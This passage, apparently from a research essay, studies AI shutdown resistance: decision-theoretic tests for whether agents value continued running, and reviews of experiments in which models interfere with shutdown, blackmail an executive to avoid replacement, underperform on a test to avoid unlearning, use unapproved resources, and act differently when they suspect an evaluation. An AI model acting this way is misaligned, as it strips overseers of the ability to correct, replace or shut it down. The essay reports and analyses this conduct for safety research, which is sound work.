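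A request to stop can also change an agent's beliefs. Thorstad points out that it gives the agent reason to think carrying on may do serious harm. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is based on this idea, with the agent treating what people do as evidence of what they want. Suppose a request convinces an output maximiser that the second step has a 5% chance of doing 100 units of damage instead of yielding 2. That step is now worth −3.1 units on average, so the agent would pay 1 unit to cut its probability by 0.8. This is good behaviour, but it doesn't show how the agent values running when nobody objects. The gap agent would not pay to stop even after such a request, though it would let people stop it.

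The range calculated above assumes that b stays the same when v changes, but under a proposal called utility indifference, b changes with v. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) credits Stuart Armstrong with the principle, which gives an agent that shuts down the reward it would have expected had it not shut down. In Allow or Resist, a one-step run would earn an extra 2 units to make up for the lost second step. Allow would then be worth 3 units and Resist 2, so the agent would allow shutdown. If the second step were worth 5, the compensation would be 5. This is equivalent to setting b to −v for each new task, so the agent refuses every offer.

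The 2017 paper considers a naive version of the correction, in which the compensation equals what the agent expects once it has reached the state where people can press the button. That may give the agent a reason to avoid the state altogether, although it will accept shutdown if avoiding the state leaves it even slightly worse off. A few free offers of a longer run could reveal this incentive. An agent that has it would accept every time, whereas a gap agent would accept only sometimes.

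*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Koen Holtman, 2019) gives a more developed version. One correction compensates the agent for the utility it loses when someone presses the button, and another stops it from anticipating the utility it could get after a press. In a toy simulation, the corrected agent took none of the available lobbying actions that would have influenced when the press came. According to Thornley, Armstrong's and Holtman's agents act as if they were certain that nobody will shut them down, so they make long-term investments even when they will almost certainly be shut down before the investments pay off. Holtman's paper notes that this description doesn't cover every corner case, because the agent's calculations include a prediction of when the press will come.

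An overseer could therefore expose gap agents by offering a choice between 1 unit in the first step and 1.5 units in the second, with a 1% chance of a second step whatever the agent chooses. The corrected agent waits for the 1.5 units. A gap agent that values a unit equally at both lengths compares 1 + 1 = 2 for taking the unit now with 0 + 1.5 = 1.5 for waiting, so it takes the unit now. The overseer needs to know the agent's exchange rate first, because a gap agent that valued a unit in the longer run more than twice as highly would also wait.

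Testing whether the agent repairs a faulty stop button would be less useful. *Human Control* (2023) models shutdown as two decisions by the agent, one before a person gives an instruction and one after. Repairing the button is part of the first decision. Thornley considers it a flaw in Armstrong's and Holtman's agents that they have no incentive to preserve their ability to respond to shutdown commands. But a neutral agent wouldn't give anything up for the repair either, if the only effect were to make an early shutdown more likely.

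An agent that wants to keep running may still refuse to pay because it expects people to retrain or replace any agent that does. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that the offer is a test, and that it would lose 100 units of future work by failing. Paying then adds an expected loss of 10 units, which has the same effect as an aversion to resisting. Raising v is less useful here, because an unusually generous offer may look even more like a test. It would be better to build the offer into ordinary work, at ordinary prices, and compare the agent's choices there with its choices in an obvious test.

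Another check is whether an agent will give up more to gain time secretly. Suppose it can gain time openly by giving up half a unit, or secretly by giving up a whole unit. The secret method's only advantage is that people are less likely to notice it and shut the agent down. Thornley argues that a neutral agent would choose the open method even if that made immediate shutdown 99% likely, because it would give up less that way, however long it ran. An agent that gives up the extra half unit for secrecy cares how long it runs. But an agent suspicious enough to hide its preference may also distrust the secret option.

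### When a gap agent resists

In the cases so far, paying changes only the probabilities of different run lengths. If the agent also expects to get more from a run of the same length when it pays, Neutrality may not determine which option it chooses. In Thornley's case Evidence of Power, Allow is the same as before and resisting still costs 1 unit. But the agent reasons that if it resists and is still running at the second step, it must be powerful, and a powerful agent could make 10 units in that step instead of 2. Allow gives more in a one-step run (1 unit compared with 0), while resisting gives more in a two-step run (10 units compared with 3).

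Neutrality does not determine the choice, because neither option is at least as good as the other at both lengths. Under Neutrality+, with a unit counting equally at each length, allowing scores 4 and resisting scores 10, so the gap agent resists every time. The output maximiser also resists, because it expects 9 units from resisting and 1.2 from allowing. An overseer who saw either agent resist would learn nothing about whether it preferred the longer run.

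How the agent resists can be more informative. Thornley points out that surviving after a weak attempt to resist is even stronger evidence of power than surviving after a serious one, so he adds a third option, in which the agent uses very few resources to resist.

| Option | One-step run | Two-step run | Neutrality+ sum | Expected output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 unit, chance 0.9 | 3 units, chance 0.1 | 4 | 1.2 |
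| Resist with many resources | 0 units, chance 0.1 | 10 units, chance 0.9 | 10 | 9 |
| Resist with few resources | 0 units, chance 0.8999 | 11 units, chance 0.1001 | 11 | 1.1 |

The gap agent makes the feeble attempt, which raises its chance of a second step by only 0.0001, while the output maximiser makes the serious one. No step counter makes the feeble attempt, because it would prefer that to Allow only if b were above about 989, and with b that high it would choose the serious attempt. An overseer who saw the feeble attempt would therefore have good evidence that the agent had no preference to keep running, even though it had resisted shutdown.

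Thornley expects such cases to matter little in practice. If an agent allows shutdown and finds itself still running, it gets a different kind of good news, a sign that people will let it pursue its goals. He thinks agents will usually be less certain of that than of their own power, so this news should matter more. Both kinds of news matter less as the agent learns what it and its overseers are likely to do, but the agent still loses something by resisting.

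A gap agent may also resist shutdown if it can commit itself before some news arrives. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent earns $2 over two steps, and a coin toss determines what comes next. Half the time, it runs for a third step that earns nothing. The other half, a third step would earn $3, but people will probably shut the agent down first, so the overall chance of earning the $3 is 10%. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that resists shutdown on its behalf and raises this chance to 40%.

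In a two-step run, the agent earns $2 with or without the robot. In a three-step run, its expected earnings are $2.50 without the robot and about $3.33 with it, because the robot makes a run of that length more likely to be profitable. If the robot is free, Neutrality alone requires the agent to build it. If a dollar counts equally at both lengths, an agent that satisfies Neutrality+ would pay up to about 41 cents for it. At $1, building the robot is worse at both lengths, so the agent refuses.

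An overseer who offered that robot for 25 cents would see a gap agent pay to resist shutdown. To avoid this, the overseer should make sure that paying changes only the agent's expenses and how likely each run length is, not what the agent can expect to earn from a run of a given length. In this example, it is enough to make the offer after the coin has landed. The agent then already knows what a third step would earn, so the robot can only make that step more likely, and a gap agent won't pay for that.

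## Removing the task and the instruction as explanations of shutdown resistance

In most published experiments on shutdown resistance, researchers interrupt a model partway through a job, tell it that a shutdown is coming and count how often it interferes. They don't test whether the model would give something up for extra running time. A high count is alarming, but *Model Incrimination* points out that a worrying action can come from ordinary confusion. The model may not know whether finishing the job or allowing the shutdown takes priority. It may know that the shutdown takes priority but care more about the job. It may value running for its own sake, or it may mistake the shutdown notice for part of a puzzle.

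These explanations predict different results when researchers change the experiment. The table covers three changes that they have tried.

| Why the model interferes | If shutdown clearly has priority | If the job is already finished | If the shutdown is permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| It doesn't know which instruction comes first | It stops | It stops | No change |
| It cares about finishing the job | It stops if it cares more about obeying | It stops | Little change |
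| It values running for its own sake | It stops if it cares more about obeying | It may continue | It interferes more |
| It thinks the notice is a puzzle | It depends on what the model takes the solution to be | It probably stops | It may interfere more, because the story is more dramatic |

### Interrupting a set of maths problems

Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do and what motivates them, ran the largest experiment. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) report more than 100,000 trials on thirteen language models. Each model was solving simple maths problems when it received a notice that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

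Thorstad reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials when the prompt didn't ask them to allow it. He finds this unsurprising, because the models had a task and no reason to think that a shutdown would do more than interrupt it. An instruction in the user's prompt to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of trials when it was also told to comply even if this interfered with its task, but in only 2% when it was told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

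The position of the instruction also mattered. Developers can put instructions in a system prompt, which comes before anything the user writes. Schlatter and colleagues found that models were consistently less likely to obey the shutdown instruction there than in the user's prompt. Across all conditions with an explicit instruction not to interfere, the highest rate of resistance was 97%. The effect of position counts against the view that the models were unsure which instruction took priority, since OpenAI trains its models to put developers' instructions above users'. Palisade doesn't know the reason for the effect. It may just be easier for a model to apply an instruction that is next to the task.

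Thorstad says the problem lies largely with Grok 4. That is true of the resistance rates when the instruction was in the user's prompt, but when it was in the system prompt, Palisade also recorded resistance in 23.4% of trials with o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model.

The calculation used for the costly-shift test shows that these rates reveal little about whether a model values running for its own sake. If interfering always works and has no other downside, the model interferes when v + nb > a. In this formula, v is the value of finishing the problems, n is the number of extra steps, b is the value of each extra step, and a is the aversion to disobeying an instruction. Without an instruction, a is zero, so interference shows only that v + nb is positive. If finishing is worth 10 units and takes five more steps, the model interferes for any b above −2. Changing the instruction changes a, so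 the results then show how a compares with v + nb, but they don't separate v from nb.

The rates don't rule out a gap agent either. In this experiment the length of the run decides whether the problems get finished, so without an instruction, allowing and interfering have the same sum under Neutrality+. A gap agent would choose between them at random, perhaps very unevenly. If it received an instruction and placed any value on obeying, it would allow shutdown every time. GPT-5's interference fell from roughly nine trials in ten to none, which fits a gap agent but also fits a model that wants to finish and cares more about obeying. The second explanation is likelier, because it would be odd for three models to randomise with almost the same strong bias towards interfering. Researchers could check by adding more problems while keeping the instruction the same. A model that weighs finishing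 against obeying should start to interfere once enough work is at stake, whereas a gap agent should not.

### Making the order of priority explicit

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, ran a similar experiment in 2025, mainly on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to collect problems one at a time and submit all its answers at the end, so a shutdown in the middle would keep it from submitting any. The researchers used a stricter criterion than Palisade's, counting the model as complying only if its very next action was to ask for the next problem, which triggered the shutdown. They ran each condition 1,000 times.

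| Condition | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance that it must allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Told that this takes priority over all other instructions, and to keep asking for problems | 100% |
| The same, and told that it will be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown request comes after it has submitted its answers | 100% |

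The 7% figure overstates the problem, because the researchers also counted submitting answers early and saving results as failures to comply. A gap agent might do both. If partial answers are worth something, submitting them early makes a short run more valuable but doesn't make a long run more likely.

Gemini's reasoning suggested that it was trying to complete the task. When it did not comply with the advance instruction, it wrote that it needed to find a way to finish, or at least to avoid losing its progress. It also wondered whether the notice was part of the real challenge in 33% of the non-compliant runs without an instruction and in 89% of the much smaller number with one. A model's stated reasoning can be misleading, so the researchers tested their interpretation by changing the instructions.

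However, their clarified instruction both gave shutdown priority and told the model to comply by continuing to ask for problems. They added the second part after noticing that Gemini sometimes did nothing, apparently because it treated this as the way to accept a shutdown. Some of the rise from 84% to 100% may therefore have come from telling the model how to comply.

The same instructions eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs. A participant in a one-week BlueDot project sprint later repeated part of this work with Palisade's code. o4-mini resisted in about 15 of 100 runs with Palisade's instruction in the system prompt, and in none with instructions modelled on DeepMind's. Zero resistance in 100 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and zero in DeepMind's 1,000 runs with a rate of up to about 0.3%.

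The condition in which Gemini had already finished its task is the best evidence against a strong preference for running for its own sake. With no work left, v is zero, so the model would interfere only if nb were greater than a. But if the model expected to gain only a few more steps, nb could be small even if it valued each step quite highly.

The threat to wipe the model should make n much larger. Suppose the model expected to lose a million future steps, and obeying was worth 100 units to it. Its compliance would then mean b was at most 0.0001. But if it thought the threat was fictional, which is quite possible given Gemini's suspicions about the notice, n was only the few steps left in the task. A stronger test would threaten the model after it had finished its task and omit the instruction to prioritize shutdown over everything else.

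Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the maths experiment is too sensitive to wording to be much evidence of a survival drive, though they do not rule out a mild preference. *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives* (2026), by Gerson Kroiz, Aditya Singh and colleagues, whom Rajamanoharan and Nanda advised, describes another apparent case of self-preservation that nearly disappeared in the same way. Models took an arithmetic test after reading that any model that scored above 50% would not be deployed and would undergo "unlearning". DeepSeek R1 scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs and o3 in about 32%, although R1 could score close to 100%.

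R1's reasoning often quoted a sentence about determining whether it could be deployed, and concluded that the user wanted a low score. Kroiz and colleagues removed the sentence and rewrote the document in two ways. R1's rate fell to 6.5% with one version and 4.2% with the other, and o3's fell to zero. They conclude that confusion about the user's wishes fully explained the low scores. That seems too strong. They also made the document longer and either labelled the threat as a note for developers or moved it into a changelog, so the models may have paid less attention to it.

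### What Palisade accepts and disputes

Palisade agrees with much of DeepMind's account of the cause, more than one might expect from the headlines. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *All Compute Is Food*, an introduction to a May 2026 podcast interview, Palisade's executive director Jeffrey Ladish attributes the behaviour to a strong drive to complete tasks rather than a proper survival drive. Palisade says it never claimed otherwise and that Nanda agrees about the importance of task completion.

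Palisade and DeepMind disagree about how far clearer instructions solve the problem. In Palisade's tests, codex-mini, an OpenAI coding model, resisted in 47% of trials even though the prompt told it to allow shutdown with the task unfinished. Futurism's *Go Out Swinging* quotes Palisade's conclusion that removing ambiguity "often does not eliminate" resistance. In DeepMind's experiment, Palisade's clearer prompts worked less well than DeepMind's own. DeepMind takes this as further evidence that the behaviour depends on wording, which would be surprising if a robust drive to survive were behind it. Palisade worries that models in ordinary use will often face conflicting instructions whose wording nobody has tuned beforehand.

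How hard each side searched for its result also matters. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, reports the criticism that researchers find such behaviour by searching for it, which leaves its frequency in ordinary use unclear. Palisade replies that it found shutdown resistance on roughly its second attempt, and that a researcher who searches long enough can also find a prompt that removes almost any behaviour. Both points seem fair, since the result from one prompt shows only that a model can comply or that it can resist.

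Palisade also looked directly for signs of a survival motive. First it changed "allow yourself to be shut down" to "allow the machine to be shut down", which reduced resistance in o3 but not in the other models. Then it warned the models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again if it shut down, and resistance rose substantially in every model tested.

We would expect that increase if b were positive, since a permanent shutdown makes n larger. But Palisade considers the warning unrealistic and thinks the models probably recognised it as fiction. DeepMind's threat to wipe the model had no such effect once shutdown had clear priority. Both results could occur if the models value running a little but care far more about following a clear instruction. They could also occur if the models don't value running at all, and the warning only made the situation look more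 like a story in which an AI fights for its life.

An informal rerun of Palisade's code on o4-mini and codex-mini tested another idea, that models treat any task as though a hidden grader will score it. The revised prompt said that once a shutdown notice arrived, the model would earn points only if it was shut down. Adding a line saying the model would never run again didn't noticeably increase resistance. This supports the view that the models are driven to complete whatever counts as the task, although the person who ran the test had developed the prompt on these same two models.

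### Threatening replacement without a conflict of goals

In all the maths experiments except DeepMind's finished-task condition, the model still had work to do. In Anthropic's 2025 study of what it calls agentic misalignment, Aengus Lynch and colleagues tried to remove the goal itself. They tested sixteen models in fictional companies. In one scenario, the model learned from company emails that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Some models blackmailed him to prevent the replacement.

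In one version, the researchers gave the model no explicit goal, and the emails said that its replacement had the same priorities and would perform better. Most models still resorted to blackmail. This makes it hard to argue that they were protecting an assigned goal that their successor would abandon, and it is better evidence of a preference to keep running than the maths experiment.

Removing the assigned goal still leaves a model with other possible reasons to stay in operation. Some models reasoned that shutting them down must be bad for the company because they had served it well. Others doubted that the replacement really had the same priorities, or distrusted the executive because of the affair. In the earlier notation, the researchers removed one part of v, but a model could still think that its future work would be valuable. A few models appealed directly to self-preservation. Lynch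 and colleagues suspected that a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the set-up all contributed, but they could not say how much each did.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) adds that the scenario made a harmful act the only way for the model to preserve its goal. Models may therefore have treated it as a problem with one solution. The review calls the case for self-preservation "weakly plausible" based on this study and one other. However, an artificial scenario doesn't necessarily exaggerate the behaviour. Lynch and colleagues found that models showed more self-preserving behaviour when they wrote that they believed the situation was real.

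A better test would keep the company's interests the same and change which system faces replacement. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) asks a model to make the same replacement decision twice, once as the system in use and once as its proposed replacement. If the model favours whichever system it has been told it is, the merits of the two systems can't explain both answers. The model could still be playing a part, or favouring itself only because it trusts itself more. An overseer could also threaten to replace an unrelated system. If the model went just as far to protect that system, we wouldn't need concern for its own survival to explain what it did.

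### Whether wanting to finish is wanting to continue

A critic might say that separating these motives doesn't matter, because a model that resists shutdown to finish its work already prefers to keep running, if only for the sake of the work. Instrumental convergence predicts this preference, and a model that has it is no easier to switch off than one that values running for its own sake.

The critic can be right under the behavioural definition, because it applies regardless of why a model chooses the longer run. If we treat the remaining trials as noise, the rates of 88% to 95% without an instruction are decent evidence that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had a preference in this sense in that experiment.

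But interfering with shutdown in one experiment doesn't show a general preference for longer runs. The overseer needs to see further choices, such as whether the model will give something up for an authorised extension when the extra time is productive. The overseer should then repeat the test on tasks that have nothing in common. If the model makes the same choice in all of them, it has something close to the general preference that worries the critic, even if b is zero.

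The overseer could also arrange for another system to solve the remaining problems if the model shuts down. A model that aims only to get the problems solved would then have no reason to interfere, but one that prefers to keep running still would. If the model stops interfering, overseers could use a reliable handover to remove this reason to resist shutdown.

Handovers won't suit every job. The critic can also reply that a model could resist shutdown consistently without a lasting wish to survive. It could receive a new goal with each task and work out each time that a shutdown would prevent it from reaching that goal.

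DeepMind's results suggest one answer. If the goal comes from the prompt, a developer can limit it there, as Rajamanoharan and Nanda did. A goal acquired in training might be much harder to override. Still, their instruction mentioned shutdown explicitly, and developers can't list every undesirable thing that a model might find useful. A general instruction to do what the user intends would be worth testing. If only the explicit instruction worked, the critic would have a strong case, although the model might just have misjudged what the user wanted from such a strange exercise.

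A model that fully complies with an explicit instruction may still want to finish the task but care more about obeying, or the instruction may change what it wants, as an order does for Thorstad's dog. Adding more problems would help to tell these explanations apart too.

### What newer models do

These results come mostly from models released in 2025. Newer experiments use different tasks and count different actions, so their lower rates don't establish that models have improved. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) comes closest to a controlled comparison of motives. It tested ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on seven realistic computing jobs. In one, the model had to submit its analyses before its machine was decommissioned. In another, it had to preserve a training run that was about to be terminated to save money.

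Each job had an approved procedure and a shortcut. The shortcut meant interfering with shutdown controls in those two jobs, and using money or computing accounts without approval in some others. The researchers then changed one condition at a time. Each rate in the table is based on 210 runs.

| Change | Shortcut rate before | Shortcut rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Block the approved procedure | 1.9% | 17.6% |
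| Make the rule against the shortcut vague | 1.9% | 6.7% |
| Permit the shortcut | 1.9% | 8.1% |
| Make the permitted shortcut useless for the job | 8.1% | 0.5% |
| Say that success is critical | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Add existential stakes to the critical ones | 1.9% | 1.4% |

Models took the shortcut much more often when it was the only way to finish, and almost never when it didn't help. This fits a drive to complete the task. Existential stakes made no visible difference, but that test compared only four cases with three, so it could easily have missed a small effect. The researchers reviewed all 86 cases in which a model took a shortcut and found that in 74 of them, the model had tried the approved procedure first and was pursuing the assigned task.

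GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took a shortcut in 168 runs each. When GPT-5.5 couldn't cover a budget shortfall because the procedure was blocked, it reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 57 of the 86 shortcut cases. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues retested these two models on the three jobs with the highest shortcut rates, again blocking the approved procedure. The models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. A reminder of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, as did an approved way to report the problem. So clearer instructions reduced the behaviour in these models too, but didn't eliminate it.

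*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested responses to stop requests directly and found average non-compliance of 0.8% to 3.6% across seven recent models, depending on the type of work. The rates were generally higher when the models could not check who had sent the request, so experimenters also have to rule out doubt about authority as an explanation.

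## Sending a stop request at different points in the work

An overseer can also keep the request the same and change when it arrives. If the billing agent is told to stop when it has checked 10 of its 900 accounts, stopping leaves nearly the whole job undone. After 890 accounts, stopping leaves only the last few checks undone, and after the final report there is no work left. If the agent's willingness to stop changes along the way, that is evidence about what it is protecting.

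### What each motive predicts

Once the job is done, an agent with a drive to finish should stop when asked, whereas one that prefers to keep running may still resist. A drive to finish might also cause the most resistance when the job is almost done, depending on how the reward is spread over the work.

Suppose a job takes 100 steps. If the agent ignores a stop request, the operator has a 2% chance of cutting it off by other means at each further step, so with r steps left its chance of finishing is 0.98ʳ. The table shows how many units four imaginary agents would expect to gain by ignoring the request.

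| What the agent values | 90 steps left | 50 steps left | 10 steps left | Job done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing, worth 10 units on the last step | 1.6 | 3.6 | 8.2 | 0 |
| Each piece of work, worth 0.1 units per step | 4.1 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Running, worth 0.1 units per step, in a run that ends with the job | 4.1 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Running, worth 0.1 units per step, in a run with no set end | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 |

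If disobeying costs each agent 3 units, the agent in the first row starts to resist after about 40 steps, while those in the second and third rows resist only up to about step 53. Resistance that rises towards the end therefore suggests a drive to finish something that is worth little until it is complete, such as a bug fix. Resistance that falls is harder to read, because an agent that values each checked account and an agent that values running would behave identically until the job ended. A request after the job is done separates them, but only if the agent expects the run to go on. (A gap agent that puts any value on obeying would stop at every point.)

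### 63,000 stop requests

In October 2026, Biyani and colleagues, including Thornley, released ShutdownMod, a method for sending stop requests at different points in a task. They take a recording of an agent at work, cut it at a chosen point, add a request to stop and observe how a model responds. The model can stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or ask for a check of the request's digital signature, which confirms whether the request came from the trusted operator. Postponing, refusing and issuing further task commands all count as non-compliance. The software blocks those commands, so no work continues.

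The recordings came from three sets of tasks: SWE-bench Verified (repairing faults in real software), Terminal-Bench 2 (jobs on a computer's command line) and SWE-chat (developers' real sessions with a coding agent). The researchers took 50 recordings from each set and tested six stop requests at ten positions in each recording. With seven models, that makes 63,000 tests. The requests were a plain order to stop, an emergency halt from a human overseer, a production incident, a scheduled shutdown, a cancelled task and a warning about the token budget, which limits how much text a model may process.

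The table gives the percentage of non-compliant replies. The last two columns come from smaller runs (300 planned replies per model and task set) in which the models could not check who had sent the request.

| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat | SWE-bench, no check | Terminal-Bench, no check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 8.7 | 47.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 8.5 | 1.7 | 16.0 | 6.7 |
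| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 11.0 | 29.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 6.7 | 4.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 3.7 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 23.0 |

Fable 5 never resisted in 3,000 tests on Terminal-Bench, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the tests used only 50 tasks. If resistance depended entirely on the task, this result would still be compatible with a true resistance rate of up to about 6%.

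Removing the signature check raised the non-compliance rate for every model on at least one benchmark, though part of the rise comes from the scoring. Without the check, every reply that registered no decision counted as non-compliance, whereas in the main runs an empty or malformed reply with no task command did not. If we count every reply that failed to stop in both sets of runs, Qwen's rate on Terminal-Bench still rises from 26.1% to 47.5% without the check, and Fable 5's from 6.1% to 23.0%. DeepSeek's falls from 28.5% to 6.7%, perhaps because the signature check made it harder to reply in the right format. Doubt about the sender therefore explains much of the resistance in some models, but not in all of them.

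### Where in the run the models resisted

Biyani and colleagues divided each benchmark recording into ten equal parts. The table shows the percentage of non-compliant replies in three of them.

| Task set and models | First tenth | Sixth tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, all models | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| SWE-bench, DeepSeek | 1.6 | 4.6 | 6.1 |
| Terminal-Bench, all models | 4.0 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
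| Terminal-Bench, DeepSeek | 1.0 | 10.7 | 8.7 |
| Terminal-Bench, Qwen | 21.6 | 11.5 | 2.9 |
| SWE-bench, no check, all models | 2.3 | 8.2 | 10.0 |
| Terminal-Bench, no check, all models | 14.8 | 16.9 | 22.9 |

On SWE-bench, resistance to stop requests generally rose towards the end, as it would if agents had a drive to finish. But DeepSeek accounted for about 70% of the difference between the first tenth and the last. On Terminal-Bench, the overall rate peaked near the middle and then fell, mostly because Qwen resisted so much at the start. DeepSeek resisted more in the later parts on both benchmarks. On SWE-chat, where the requests came between 10% and 90% of the way through, the overall rate stayed between 1.2% and 1.5%.

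Without the signature check, the rates on both benchmarks were higher in the last tenth than in the first. The rise on Terminal-Bench was uneven, with a drop to 14.3% in the ninth tenth, and these runs were small. Still, the rise suggests that the fall in the main Terminal-Bench runs isn't a fixed feature of those tasks.

Position is also only a rough measure of progress, because it counts messages (or, on Terminal-Bench, the outputs the agent received). An agent might do most of the work in the first half of its messages and spend the rest checking it. Later requests may also look less like a test. External judges gave SWE-chat transcripts an average score of 0.85 for looking like an evaluation when the request came early, and 0.74 when it came late. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test could therefore resist late requests more, even if being near the end of the task had no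 effect on it. This is unlikely to explain the SWE-bench trend, because the scores for SWE-bench transcripts barely changed with position.

### The reasons in the replies

A separate model read the non-compliant replies and gave each a single label for its stated reason. The table shows the main labels as percentages of the labelled replies.

| Stated reason | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
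|---|---|---|---|
| The task comes first | 12.0 | 22.0 | 25.8 |
| The work is nearly finished | 14.4 | 5.4 | 8.0 |
| The request seems suspicious | 7.8 | 38.6 | 20.7 |
| No reason given | 52.1 | 23.9 | 9.1 |

Biyani and colleagues warn that these labels record the explanations the agents gave and do not establish what motivated them. Some of the replies may not be resistance. In 18.5% of the labelled SWE-chat cases, the model said it accepted the request and asked for no delay, but then chose the command for postponing, apparently by mistake.

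The labels help explain the two trends. On Terminal-Bench, replies that called the request suspicious made up 2.8% of all replies in the first tenth and 0.3% in the last. Most came from Qwen, which rarely used the signature check in these cases. Without the suspicious replies, non-compliance was 1.1% in the first tenth, 3.5% in the sixth and 1.6% in the last. The high starting rate therefore had more to do with distrust of the sender than with any wish to protect a long run.

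On SWE-bench, agents never claimed to be nearly finished in the first four tenths of the work, and they made this claim most often in the ninth tenth. In one case, Kimi verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because its fix was complete but not yet submitted. Such claims appeared in only about 24 of 21,000 replies and explain only part of the trend. The share of replies in which the agent continued without giving a reason rose from 0.05% to 0.77%, which accounts for most of the overall increase. These replies could come from a drive to finish, or from a habit of continuing that grows stronger as the record fills with the agent's own commands.

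The request cancelling the task also told the agent that nobody would use its changes. An agent that cared only about the result would then have little reason to resist, while one that valued running would have as much reason as before. Of the six requests, cancellation produced the lowest rate of resistance on all three task sets (0.5% on SWE-bench, 1.1% on Terminal-Bench and 0.3% on SWE-chat). This is only weak evidence that resistance comes from concern for the task, because the requests differed in several ways at once, the next-lowest rates were close, and without the signature check the overseer's emergency halt produced less resistance than cancellation did.

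A drive to finish could reasonably explain DeepSeek's behavior on SWE-bench, and distrust explains much of Qwen's on Terminal-Bench. A preference for running for its own sake isn't necessary to explain either pattern. These results can't rule out a weak preference of that kind, though, because every request arrived while the recorded run was under way.

### Looking for the missing conditions

ShutdownMod does not send a stop request after the work is done or attach a penalty to continuing. Adding these two conditions would give more evidence about whether an agent prefers to keep running.

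DeepMind's maths experiment included the first, and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied, but that was one model on one task.

An agent that kept running after finishing its work would not necessarily be showing a preference. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) examines agents that navigate an environment, handle objects in it, and should report when they have reached their goal. One model, InternVL3.5-38B, reached the goal in 399 episodes but failed to end 201 of them with a report. Most of its actions after reaching the goal were further navigation commands. Gemini 3.1 Pro had only four such failures. Nobody had asked these agents to stop, and they may not have recognized that they were done. Before sending a late stop request, an overseer should therefore tell the agent that its work is complete and accepted, and that the session will otherwise stay open.

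*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) compares stop requests made before and during a task, using agents that connect to a server to carry out routine checks. In a small first experiment, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini withdrew in all ten trials when a login notice prohibited automated access. When a stop request arrived after their first or second command, the same two models stopped in none of 40 trials. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of trials when interrupted in the same way.

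This contrast might arise because an agent becomes more committed once it has started, but it might also arise because the two messages differed. One put the server off limits, and the other interrupted a job the agent had permission to do. The placement of the stop request also mattered. The two OpenAI models never mentioned it when it came at the end of a command's output, but always mentioned it when it came in the conversation itself, and still carried on. In the first case, the models may have overlooked the request, and an overseer could mistake that for resistance.

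Apart from the offers that Cullen and colleagues made to language models, a hypothetical game comes closest to measuring how much a model would give up to avoid shutdown. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) told models to maximise their points by choosing 1, 2 or 3, each worth that many points. Choosing 3 would also bring a shutdown, with its length given on a scale from 0 to 10, or in another version a risk of deletion. A model that avoided the shutdown gave up at least one point.

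The researchers estimated the level at which each model would start to give up points more often than not, and the results varied widely. For shutdown, this level was 0.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.3 for GPT-5. The GPT-5 figure is above the top of the scale, so GPT-5 usually took the points. Claude Opus 4.1 did not respond to the length of a shutdown, but it started to give up points as soon as there was any risk of deletion.

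A model might give up a point now to earn more later. To test this, Mikaelson and colleagues repeated the game and told the models it was the final round. Gemini's choices hardly changed, which is evidence against that explanation. The remaining explanation seems to be a preference to keep running.

But these results are weak evidence of what an agent would give up to keep running during real work. The models answered a single prompt with a single digit, and nothing real was at stake. The shutdown was also temporary, so it might not have ended the run. Gemini also gave up points to avoid human oversight or a cut in computing power, so it may have been avoiding whatever the prompt presented as a penalty. Mikaelson and colleagues found coherent trade-offs in only 5 of 48 combinations of model and penalty.

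ShutdownMod could include both conditions with modest changes. The researchers could extend each recording past the point where the user accepts the work and send the same six requests. In separate trials with no request, they could offer the agent more time if it gives up something it has already shown it cares about.

### Stopping when told and preferring to stop

An agent that passes every one of these tests and always stops when asked may still prefer to keep running. Thorstad draws a distinction that shows why, although he uses it for a different purpose.

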